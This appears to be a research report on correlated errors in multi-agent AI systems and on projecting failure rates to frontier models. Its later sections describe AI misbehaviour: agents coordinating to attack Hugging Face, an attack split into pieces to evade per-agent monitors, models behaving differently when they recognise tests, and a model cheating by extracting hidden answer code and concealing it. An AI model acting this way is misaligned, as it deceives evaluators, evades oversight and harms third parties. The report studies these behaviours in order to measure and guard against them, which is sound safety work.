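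When there are many possible answers, voting can work better than these examples suggest. If the agents that are wrong all give different answers, the correct one can win with fewer than half the votes. For repeated samples from one model, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, so more samples can't correct the vote on the other questions.

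All of this assumes that agents vote before seeing each other's answers. If they defer to the first agent to answer, as Bajaj and colleagues report for larger models, five votes may be no more reliable than one.

### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that different models tend to make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 130 models. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the study measured how much more they agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would. Two models that chose different wrong answers did not count as agreeing. The study then grouped models by accuracy and compared those from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

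*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company.

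One possible explanation is that strong models miss only the hardest questions, which might mislead any model in the same way. Goel and colleagues checked this and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but the researchers don't claim to have found its cause.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) extend the evidence to much newer models. They asked models which of two responses was better and compared the answers with reference labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 percent accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95 percent interval, 0.42 to 0.68). Five small open-weight models averaged 66 percent, with an error correlation of 0.20. By the formula above, the three frontier models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent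 judges.

We can see how this affects extrapolation by comparing each group's results with what we would expect if its judges made errors independently. The calculations are original to this report and assume that the judges in each group are equally accurate.

| | Majority wrong if errors were independent | Majority actually wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 22% | 29.5% | 1.3 |
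| Three frontier models | 1.8% | 6.7% | 3.7 |

Assuming independence would have underestimated the weaker group's error rate only slightly, but the frontier group's by almost a factor of four. Multiplying the frontier estimate by 1.3, the correction factor for the weaker group, would have raised it only to 2.4 percent. The frontier group was still much more reliable in absolute terms, so these results don't show that better models make worse groups.

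Mislabelled examples may exaggerate the frontier models' correlation. If the reference label is wrong, all the good judges will seem to make the same error. If judges are marked wrong only 8 percent of the time, mislabelling 3 percent of the pairs would produce a correlation of about 0.36 even if their real errors were independent (calculated for this reference). Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 percent of the labels barely affected the correlation, but they report this for the open-weight judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

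Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. In the same study, frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Adding the five weak judges to a group of six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two kinds of model made different errors. But majority accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, below the 93.3 percent for a group of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

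Models also make correlated errors on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but a majority vote can do worse than the best model even without correlated errors, because it counts weak and strong models equally.

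Multiple-choice tests can also understate how often all models fail on the same question, because a weak model may guess correctly. Chen gave a group of models 79 science questions with and without answer options. At least one model was right on every question with options, but all the models were wrong on 10 questions (12.7 percent) without them. The format without options is probably closer to what agents face, since they mostly do open-ended work. In a group of 67 models, all failed on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 8 percent). No method of picking one of their answers could have solved those problems.

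Most multi-agent systems run several copies of one model, and copies make more similar errors than different models do. In one comparison by Chen, who works for the company KAIKAKU, the error correlation was 0.80 between repeated samples of the same model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. Groups of three different models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than groups sampled from a single model, though Chen says the size of this gain depends on how he split the samples.

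### Identical choices

Agents can also cause problems by making the same choice, even when none of them has made an error. In an early version of Anthropic's fantasy game experiment, 30 copies of a model started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". This caused a conflict, but choosing that name would not have counted as a failure in any test of a single agent, because the name would have worked well for one agent alone.

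The same thing happened when agents had much more freedom. Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without suggesting a subject, and several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it told another group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

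Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be built on Claude. That seems right for agents belonging to different users. But if a company starts hundreds of subagents with the same model and nearly the same instructions, they would be much more like the agents in the experiments. Anthropic's observations are examples, not a comparison across models, so they don't show whether newer models conform more.

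### What happened in 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents directly with groups in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The April 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and an arrangement of agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, crafting items in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line tasks.

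The team tested a single agent and four kinds of group. In an independent group, agents worked alone, and software joined their results without comparing them. In a centralised group, an orchestrator agent assigned the work and checked it. Agents in a decentralised group debated as equals, and a hybrid group had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. All five arrangements had the same tools, task prompts and total computing budget, so a group could not perform better merely by doing more work.

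The paper's best-known result is its error amplification factor, which is 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for centralised ones. The factor estimates, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent groups fail 17 times as often as one agent, which would be impossible here because single agents already failed on 53 percent of tasks. The last column of the table, calculated for this reference from the average success rates, compares how often each arrangement failed at the task.

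| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error amplification in traces | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The paper itself reports a ratio of failure rates of about 1.1 to 1.3, perhaps because it averages the results differently. With either ratio, the effect on finished tasks is small compared with the amplification factor, which did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included the other measures of coordination.

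The averages hide large differences between tasks. Centralised groups solved 63.1 percent of financial analysis tasks, while single agents solved 34.9 percent. The agents in a group could research company filings, news and operations in parallel and combine what they found. On Minecraft crafting, independent groups solved 17.0 percent of tasks, while single agents solved 56.8 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. A centralised group split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents and spent much of its budget on messages. A factor for converting single-agent failure rates into group failure rates would have to be well below 1 for financial analysis and well above 1 for Minecraft.

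Groups also had coordination failures, such as misunderstanding a message or disagreeing about who does what. The rate of these failures was 1.8 percent in centralised groups, 3.2 percent in decentralised ones and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones. A single agent's rate is zero by definition, so multiplying it could not have predicted the group rates. Centralised groups partly made up for these failures by catching other errors. For example, they were less likely to forget facts established earlier in the task.

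More capable models solved more tasks, with success 12.6 percentage points higher for each standard deviation on the paper's capability index (p = 0.008). The evidence is weaker after allowing for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (p = 0.059). Capability did not significantly change the effects of efficiency, message density or the number of tools (p = 0.65, 0.46 and 0.11). The study therefore found no clear sign that better models are less affected by coordination overhead, but with only six benchmarks it could easily have missed such an effect. It also used a single amplification factor for each arrangement, so it can't show whether errors spread less in groups built on better models.

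Kim, Gu and colleagues report that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. They call this their most robust result, but the p-values they cite for it, 0.004 and 0.018, belong to a different term in their model, which shows only that higher single-agent success goes with higher success overall. The term for diminishing returns from extra agents has a p-value of 0.105 after adjusting for the benchmarks. The 45 percent rule may still be a useful rule of thumb, since it fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line work.

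The team also tried its formula on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using web research tasks. All three had a capability score of 75, slightly above the range on which the team had fitted the formula, so it gave them identical predictions. It predicted 52 percent success for single agents, but the models achieved 45, 36 and 34 percent. For all three models, it also wrongly predicted that hybrid groups would do best. In earlier tests on held-out configurations within the fitted range, the formula had correctly predicted the best arrangement 87 percent of the time.

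The three models' best groups had success rates of 48 to 50 percent, a much narrower range than that of their single agents. Gemini 3.0 Flash gained 14 percentage points from working in a group, while GPT-5.2 gained only 3. GPT-5.2 was clearly the best single agent, but Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best group by a small margin.

### About 700 of 1,200 agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues mostly tested groups of three or four agents, and never more than nine workers. In July 2026, a far larger group of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

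That is 58 percent of the agents, but they did not act independently, so the result does not amount to 1,200 separate measurements of how likely an agent is to join. If they had acted independently, the 95 percent interval would be about 56 to 61 percent. With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, the formula for effective votes counts the 1,200 agents as about 10 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 30 to 82 percent (calculated for this reference). Even that interval applies only to agents in the same unusual conditions. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for the test and used models that were less inclined to refuse cyber tasks.

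A single-agent test would not necessarily have predicted the number either, because agents may have influenced each other. Suppose 12 of 1,200 agents start misbehaving on their own, and each agent that misbehaves leads a further R agents to join, on average. As long as R is below 1 and the group is large, the final number is about

12 / (1 − R)

Suppose 12 agents in a large group start a behaviour on their own, and each agent that takes part leads an average of R others to join. If R is 0.5, 24 agents end up taking part, and if R is 0.9, 120 do (these numbers are invented). If R is above 1, the behaviour can spread through much of the group. Testing agents one at a time measures how many would start on their own, but it does not measure R.

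Some evidence from the incident fits this kind of spread. Anderson reports that agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and that information from other agents helped them do things they might not have managed alone. But he thinks an agent was unlikely to find the shared message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents who joined may therefore have been easier to persuade. He thinks it is unclear how strongly the agents influenced each other, and many details of the models' training were still unknown when he wrote.

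A common environment could also explain why so many agents did the same thing. Copies of one model, faced with the same obstacle, might each have chosen to attack without encouragement from the others. Anderson treats this as a separate cause of correlated misbehaviour. Testing one agent many times in the same environment could reveal a bad response to that environment, but not a tendency to follow other agents.

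### Why safe agents may not make a safe group

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes more generally that safety properties often don't compose. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, and it may have a dangerous ability that none of them has alone. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which each agent is corrigible (it accepts correction by people) but the group is not.

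The espionage campaign that used Claude is his clearest example. Each agent received only a harmless-looking piece of the operation, so a monitor checking each agent's work separately could find nothing worth stopping, even though together the pieces made up a cyberattack.

This argument shows that testing each agent is not enough to establish that a group is safe. Anderson says only that groups are "often" less safe than their members, and the argument doesn't show how often. Groups can also be safer, since one agent can stop another's mistake. Anderson mentions research by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents easy to prevent at present, though he suspects such spread is hard to simulate realistically.

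Groups also do not always gain abilities out of proportion to their size. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, the 45 Mythos Preview agents working together found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the coordinated group used about four times as many tokens, and about half of its finds were outside the main directories where Anthropic had told the separate agents to look. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number per token. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where agents can combine discoveries and act before defenders respond.

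To guard against many agents failing together, he recommends monitoring them with a different model, preferably from a different family. This should help if the monitor notices problems that the agents overlook. In the tests of GPT, Claude and Grok, however, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company, which gives some reason to doubt that changing the developer will be enough. Those judges were choosing the better of two responses, so a separate test would be needed to measure how often a monitor overlooks the same dangerous act as the agents it watches.

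## How can a failure rate be projected to a frontier system, and how far can the projection be trusted?

Researchers can project a failure rate to a frontier system by measuring it on a model ladder, fitting a curve to the results and reading off the value at the frontier model's capability score. The arithmetic is simple, but very different curves can fit the tested models about equally well and then give different failure rates at the frontier, where there are no measurements to choose between them. Such forecasts have a fair record on benchmark scores, but there is hardly any evidence of how well they predict failures in groups of agents.

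### Fitting a curve to a ladder

Suppose a team runs the same multi-agent system 100 times with each of three models, and agents repeat a finished step in 60, 40 and 23 of the runs (invented numbers). The models score 125, 135 and 145 on the ECI, roughly the range from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team wants to estimate the failure rate at 167, Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra.

A straight line through the three rates reaches −18 percent at 167, which is impossible. Statisticians avoid this by fitting the line to the logit of the rate instead:

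logit(r) = ln(r / (1 − r))

If r is the failure rate, the odds of failure are r / (1 − r). The logarithm of the odds, called the logit, can take any value, so a straight line fitted to it never produces a failure rate below 0 or above 100 percent.

| ECI | Failure rate | Odds of failure | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 135 | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 145 | 23% | 0.30 | −1.21 |

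The logit falls by about 0.81 for every ten points, so the odds of failure drop by slightly more than half. GPT-6 Astra is 42 points above the weakest model, which gives

logit(r) = 0.405 − 0.0807 × 42 ≈ −2.98

Converting back gives r = 1 / (1 + e^2.98) ≈ 0.048, or about 5 percent. The 95% interval is about 2 to 12 percent (calculated for this reference, like the other figures for this ladder).

This curve, called a logistic curve, keeps falling towards zero. But some failures may have a cause that better models can't remove, such as a framework that deletes part of the conversation history. The rate would then level off at a floor. With a floor of 15 percent, the curve is

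r = 0.15 + 0.85 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ECI))

where a and b are the values that bring it closest to the measurements.

| ECI | Measured | Logistic curve | Curve with a 15% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| 135 | 40% | 40% | 38% |
| 145 | 23% | 23% | 24% |
| 155 | – | 12% | 18% |
| 167 | – | 5% | 16% |

The curve with a floor misses the measurements by less than two percentage points, and chance alone would typically shift each measurement by four or five. The measurements from the three models therefore give no good reason to prefer either curve, although one predicts three times as many failures at the frontier as the other. The interval of 2 to 12 percent excludes 16 percent because it assumes the shape of the curve is correct.

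Testing a fourth model would help the team choose between the curves, especially if that model is close to the frontier. With a model at 155, the team would need about 320 runs to keep the chance of picking the wrong curve below 5 percent. With a model at 167, it would need only 100 runs, because the plain curve predicts about 5 failures in those runs and the curve with a floor predicts about 16. The team could choose the curve with a floor if it saw ten or more failures and the plain curve otherwise.

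The three original measurements are not enough to estimate the floor reliably. The best fit has no floor, but a floor of 20 percent is also within sampling error, and it predicts a rate of just over 20 percent at the frontier. Labelling errors can also create a floor, since a judge with a 3 percent false-positive rate would still produce a measured failure rate of 3 percent after the failure had disappeared.

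Research on training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has run into similar problems. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty grows with distance from the tested models and that estimating a floor adds further uncertainty. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), formulas with two, three and five adjustable parameters fitted a set of small models with errors of 4.7, 2.7 and 2.1 percent. The three-parameter formula had the lowest error on larger models left out of the fit, so adding parameters to a formula can improve its fit to the tested models while making its predictions for larger ones less accurate.

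There is some evidence for the S-shaped (logistic) curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared it with a more flexible curve on closed frontier models' scores on difficult science questions, and the two were largely similar. That supports the logistic curve within the range of models tested, but not 22 points beyond it.

### How well have such forecasts done?

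Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced much of the method in 2024 under the name observational scaling laws. They compared existing models instead of training a new series. They condensed each model's benchmark scores into a few numbers, the first of which captured about 80 percent of the variation, and used S-shaped curves to predict performance on other tasks. The ECI can serve as that first number.

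In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach to predict how well the best agents would perform at a future date. They fitted a straight line from release date to a model's Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo to benchmark scores. To check the method, they fitted it to the older models in a set of 38 and predicted the scores of the newer ones. The typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, but some of these predictions looked only two months ahead.

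In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 agents would score 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, when run in a simple framework, and 87 percent in the best available ones. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of the time. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they hadn't accounted for models that use more computing power to reason before answering, but their higher forecast was slightly too high.

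The forecast implied that agents would fail on 13 percent of the tasks, but Opus 4.5 failed on 19 percent, about one and a half times as many. The error of 6 points is small relative to the success rate of 81 percent but large relative to the failure rate. As success rates approach 100 percent, even a small error in the forecast success rate can make the implied failure rate badly wrong.

METR's time-horizon measurements offer another check. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes and described this as on trend. But METR's range ran from 75 to 350 minutes, and a model well off the trend could have fallen within it, so the result supports the trend less than it seems to.

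Weak models create a different problem when they fail nearly every time, because their results then show almost nothing about the trend. In ChatDev, for instance, CodeLlama and Qwen both repeated finished steps in nearly every run. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this problem for benchmarks on which small models score near zero. They made each problem easier in steps, for example by revealing more and more of a worked solution, until even the small models solved some of them. They then fitted one curve to model size and amount of help together, and used it to estimate how a large model would perform with no help.

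The curves were fitted without the largest models. In one series, a curve fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power predicted that model's score of 25.9 percent to within 3 percentage points, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the series and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The main comparisons used series in which some models scored zero and others did not, and such series provide little information for fitting ordinary curves.

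A team studying ChatDev could try the same method by giving the agents an increasingly complete list of finished steps. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to help predict performance on long agent tasks, but they tested hints only on mathematics and exam questions. Neither they nor Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict coordination failures among agents.

Kim and colleagues' formula comes closest to projecting failure rates to frontier systems, though it predicts success rates for single agents and groups, not named failure modes. When they applied it to three newer frontier models on web research tasks, its average error was 7.7 percentage points overall and 6.1 for groups. In tests on held-out configurations from all six benchmarks, it explained only 37 percent of the variation in success. A simpler version with a general capability score, the number of tools and the number of agents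 explained 36 percent, so the full formula's 16 extra parameters barely improved the predictions.

Changing the capability score helped more. When Kim and colleagues replaced the general index with each model's average success as a single agent on the same six benchmarks, the formula explained 41 percent. The two scores correlated at only 0.45. This suggests plotting failure rates against a score from similar tasks as well as against the ECI when making a projection, which requires running every model on those tasks first.

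### Failures too rare to appear in a test

No curve can be fitted to a failure that none of the tested models showed. A test without failures still limits how common the failure can be in the tested system. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

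(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a company whose agents complete a million runs a month would expect 10,000 failures a month. To show with 95% confidence that it should expect no more than one a month, the company would need three million runs without a failure.

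In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, none of the 44 runs with the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol led to unsanctioned action. By the rule of three, the five models' average rate could still be nearly 7 percent, higher than the 3 percent measured for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 run in 35). These runs therefore don't show that the five models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In this rule, n is the number of independent runs, so a run with 1,000 interacting agents counts once, not 1,000 times. The rule holds only if the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses 23 percent of them, the limit rises to about 3.9/n. The limit also applies only to the model and conditions tested, so a test of a small model that finds no failures sets no limit for a frontier model, which might behave in new ways.

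Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from a test without failures. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it will produce the unwanted behaviour on any one attempt. A request that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000 would probably pass an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.1 percent. Among a larger number of queries, the most dangerous one will usually have a higher probability, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a pattern. If p is the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n, then

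−ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with ln n

Suppose p is 0.1 percent for the most dangerous query in 100 and 1 percent for the most dangerous in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase in the number of queries cuts it by another third, it would be about 2.0 at 100,000 queries, and the most dangerous of them would succeed about 13 percent of the time.

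Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in each small test and compared the forecasts with the results of larger tests. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast for misuse was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a danger that hasn't yet appeared, but not to estimate how much harm it will do.

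The method could apply to groups of models if researchers treated each starting situation as a query and ran it many times. But Jones and colleagues tested only single models, and they forecast failures over more queries to the same model, not failures of a more capable one. They also didn't study deployments where the queries differ from those in the test.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating very small elicitation probabilities, which could be used in these forecasts. The method samples from a model's internal activations because text can't be varied gradually, so outside researchers would need the developer's help to use it on a closed frontier model. Applying it to a group of agents would be harder still, because the failure may depend on what several models do in turn.

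### What can break the trend

A failure rate can rise and then fall as models improve, but a logistic curve can only do one or the other. The rate may rise because a better model reaches more of the points where the failure is possible. In the earlier example of a coder and a reviewer, the better model more often produced programs worth checking, which raised the rate of wrong approval from 24 to 36 percent. A third model might produce such a program in every run but wrongly approve only 10 percent of them, which would lower the rate to 10 percent. A projection from the first two models would have put it above 36 percent.

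In MetaGPT, early stops rose from 26 percent of runs with CodeLlama to 47 percent with Qwen. Another increase of the same size on the logit scale would bring the rate to 69 percent (calculated for this reference). But the rate could just as well fall if a stronger model learned to check that the work was finished. If researchers recorded how many runs reach each stage, they could fit separate curves for reaching the stage and for failing there. Those curves are less likely to change direction than a single curve for the overall rate.

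Scoring each run as pass or fail can also hide a gradual improvement. This table assumes a job with 50 independent steps in which a single error makes the run fail.

| Error rate per step | Runs that fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 2% | 64% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 22% |

Halving the per-step error rate from 10 to 5 percent barely changes the number of failed runs, whereas halving it from 2 to 1 percent prevents more than a third of them. A team that tested only the two weakest models might conclude that better models hardly reduce the failure. Counting errors per step would have shown the improvement. Gumaan's results show why a finer measure matters. His six models would have repeated a failed call word for word in only 19 percent of test cases, but recording the failure made a repeat more likely in at least 90 percent of cases.

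New training methods can break a trend that has held for years. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through larger training runs on text, and they acknowledged that reasoning models might invalidate their forecasts. A much smaller change in training may break a trend in harmful conduct. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than Opus 4.7 after Anthropic dropped part of the model's business training, and a capability score contains no information about such decisions.

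Models that recognise a test create a bias that can look like progress. Let g be the share of test runs in which the agents realise they are being tested, and suppose they never misbehave in those runs. The measured rate is then

measured rate = (1 − g) × true rate

If three models each have a true rate of 10 percent but recognise 10, 30 and 60 percent of tests (invented numbers), and behave well in the tests they recognise, their measured rates will be 9, 7 and 4 percent. A curve through these points would predict even less misconduct from the next model, although only the ability to recognise tests has improved. Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate, as some agents in Andon Labs' simulations justified their actions on the grounds that nothing was real.

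The problem is already relevant to frontier models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed substantial awareness of being tested and reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate. It also found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a steep fall in the measured rate of misconduct can't be counted as an improvement until evaluators have ruled out concealment.

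### One model, three time horizons

The same evaluation shows how much can depend on the definition of failure. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent framework.

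| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. At a rough rate of five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, that difference equals about 23 points, or more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier (calculated for this reference). The same runs could therefore place this model far behind the trend or far ahead of it, depending on how cheating is counted.

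Counting cheating as failure shows how often users get honest work. Counting it as success gives a better idea of what the model can achieve when rules don't restrain it, though it may exaggerate this if the trick works only in the test. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it relied partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models. Because METR used the trend to assess the model, the model could not serve as an independent test of the trend.

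With groups of agents, it is more often unclear whether failure rates from different studies measure the same outcome. A projection would be meaningless if it combined rates from a study of how conflicts end, such as Anthropic's count of truces, with rates from a study of whether any sabotage occurred.

### Testing a projection

A team should define each failure in writing before the first run, including how it will treat cheating and any harm that agents later undo. It should use the same framework, tasks, prompts, tools, token budget and judge for every model. Small changes to the framework can matter more than a better model. When Gumaan replaced the failed call in the transcript with an automatically generated description of the error, exact repeats of the call disappeared.

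Five models of increasing capability are a sensible minimum for the projection, since three are too few to show whether the failure rate levels off. Some should come from the same developer, to limit differences in training, and some from others, to show whether the trend is specific to that developer. The team should fit at least two plausible curves to the failure rates of all but the most capable model, and publish each curve's prediction for that model before testing it.

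This test is useful only if the held-out model is far enough above the others. In the invented ladder, a logistic curve fitted to the first two models predicts 23 percent for the third, exactly the measured rate. A curve with a 15 percent floor predicts 26 percent, also well within sampling error. Both curves would pass the test, but one would be badly wrong at 167. If the frontier is 20 points away, the held-out model should ideally be about 20 points above the rest.

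For every model and framework, the team should report the number of runs, the number with each failure, and the number that reached the point where the failure could occur. It should count cheating separately so that readers can apply a different definition.

The last step is a small direct test of the frontier system, with the same framework and permissions it will have in use. If 5 of 100 runs fail, the 95% interval is about 2 to 11 percent (calculated for this reference). The interval from the logistic projection, which used 300 runs of weaker models, was almost the same width and also depended on the assumed shape of the curve. A projection is therefore a poor substitute for running a frontier model that is already available. Projections are more useful before a model's release, or when a realistic test would be dangerous or too expensive.

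The cost depends mainly on the length of the runs. Suppose a single agent uses 500,000 output tokens per task. Kim and colleagues' centralised groups took 3.8 times as many turns as single agents, so a group might use 1.9 million tokens if tokens grew in proportion to turns. At $40 per million, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 runs would cost $7,600. Another 400 runs with four cheaper models at $10 per million would also cost $7,600 (calculated for this reference, ignoring input tokens). Labelling all 500 traces would add about $1,150 at the prices Cemri and colleagues paid, and more if the traces were longer. Checking 30 traces by hand would take about 24 hours at the pace of their experts.

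A team without the budget for all of these tests should keep the frontier test and drop some of the weaker models. In the invented ladder, 100 frontier runs would be enough to distinguish a 5 percent failure rate from a 16 percent one, which no affordable number of runs at 125 could do.

Rare failures are much more expensive to test for. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs requires about 30,000 runs without that failure, or $2.3 million at the same price. For rare failures, developers can restart agents from the moments just before a failure is most likely, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They then have to estimate how often real runs reach such moments, and deployment records are the best source for that.
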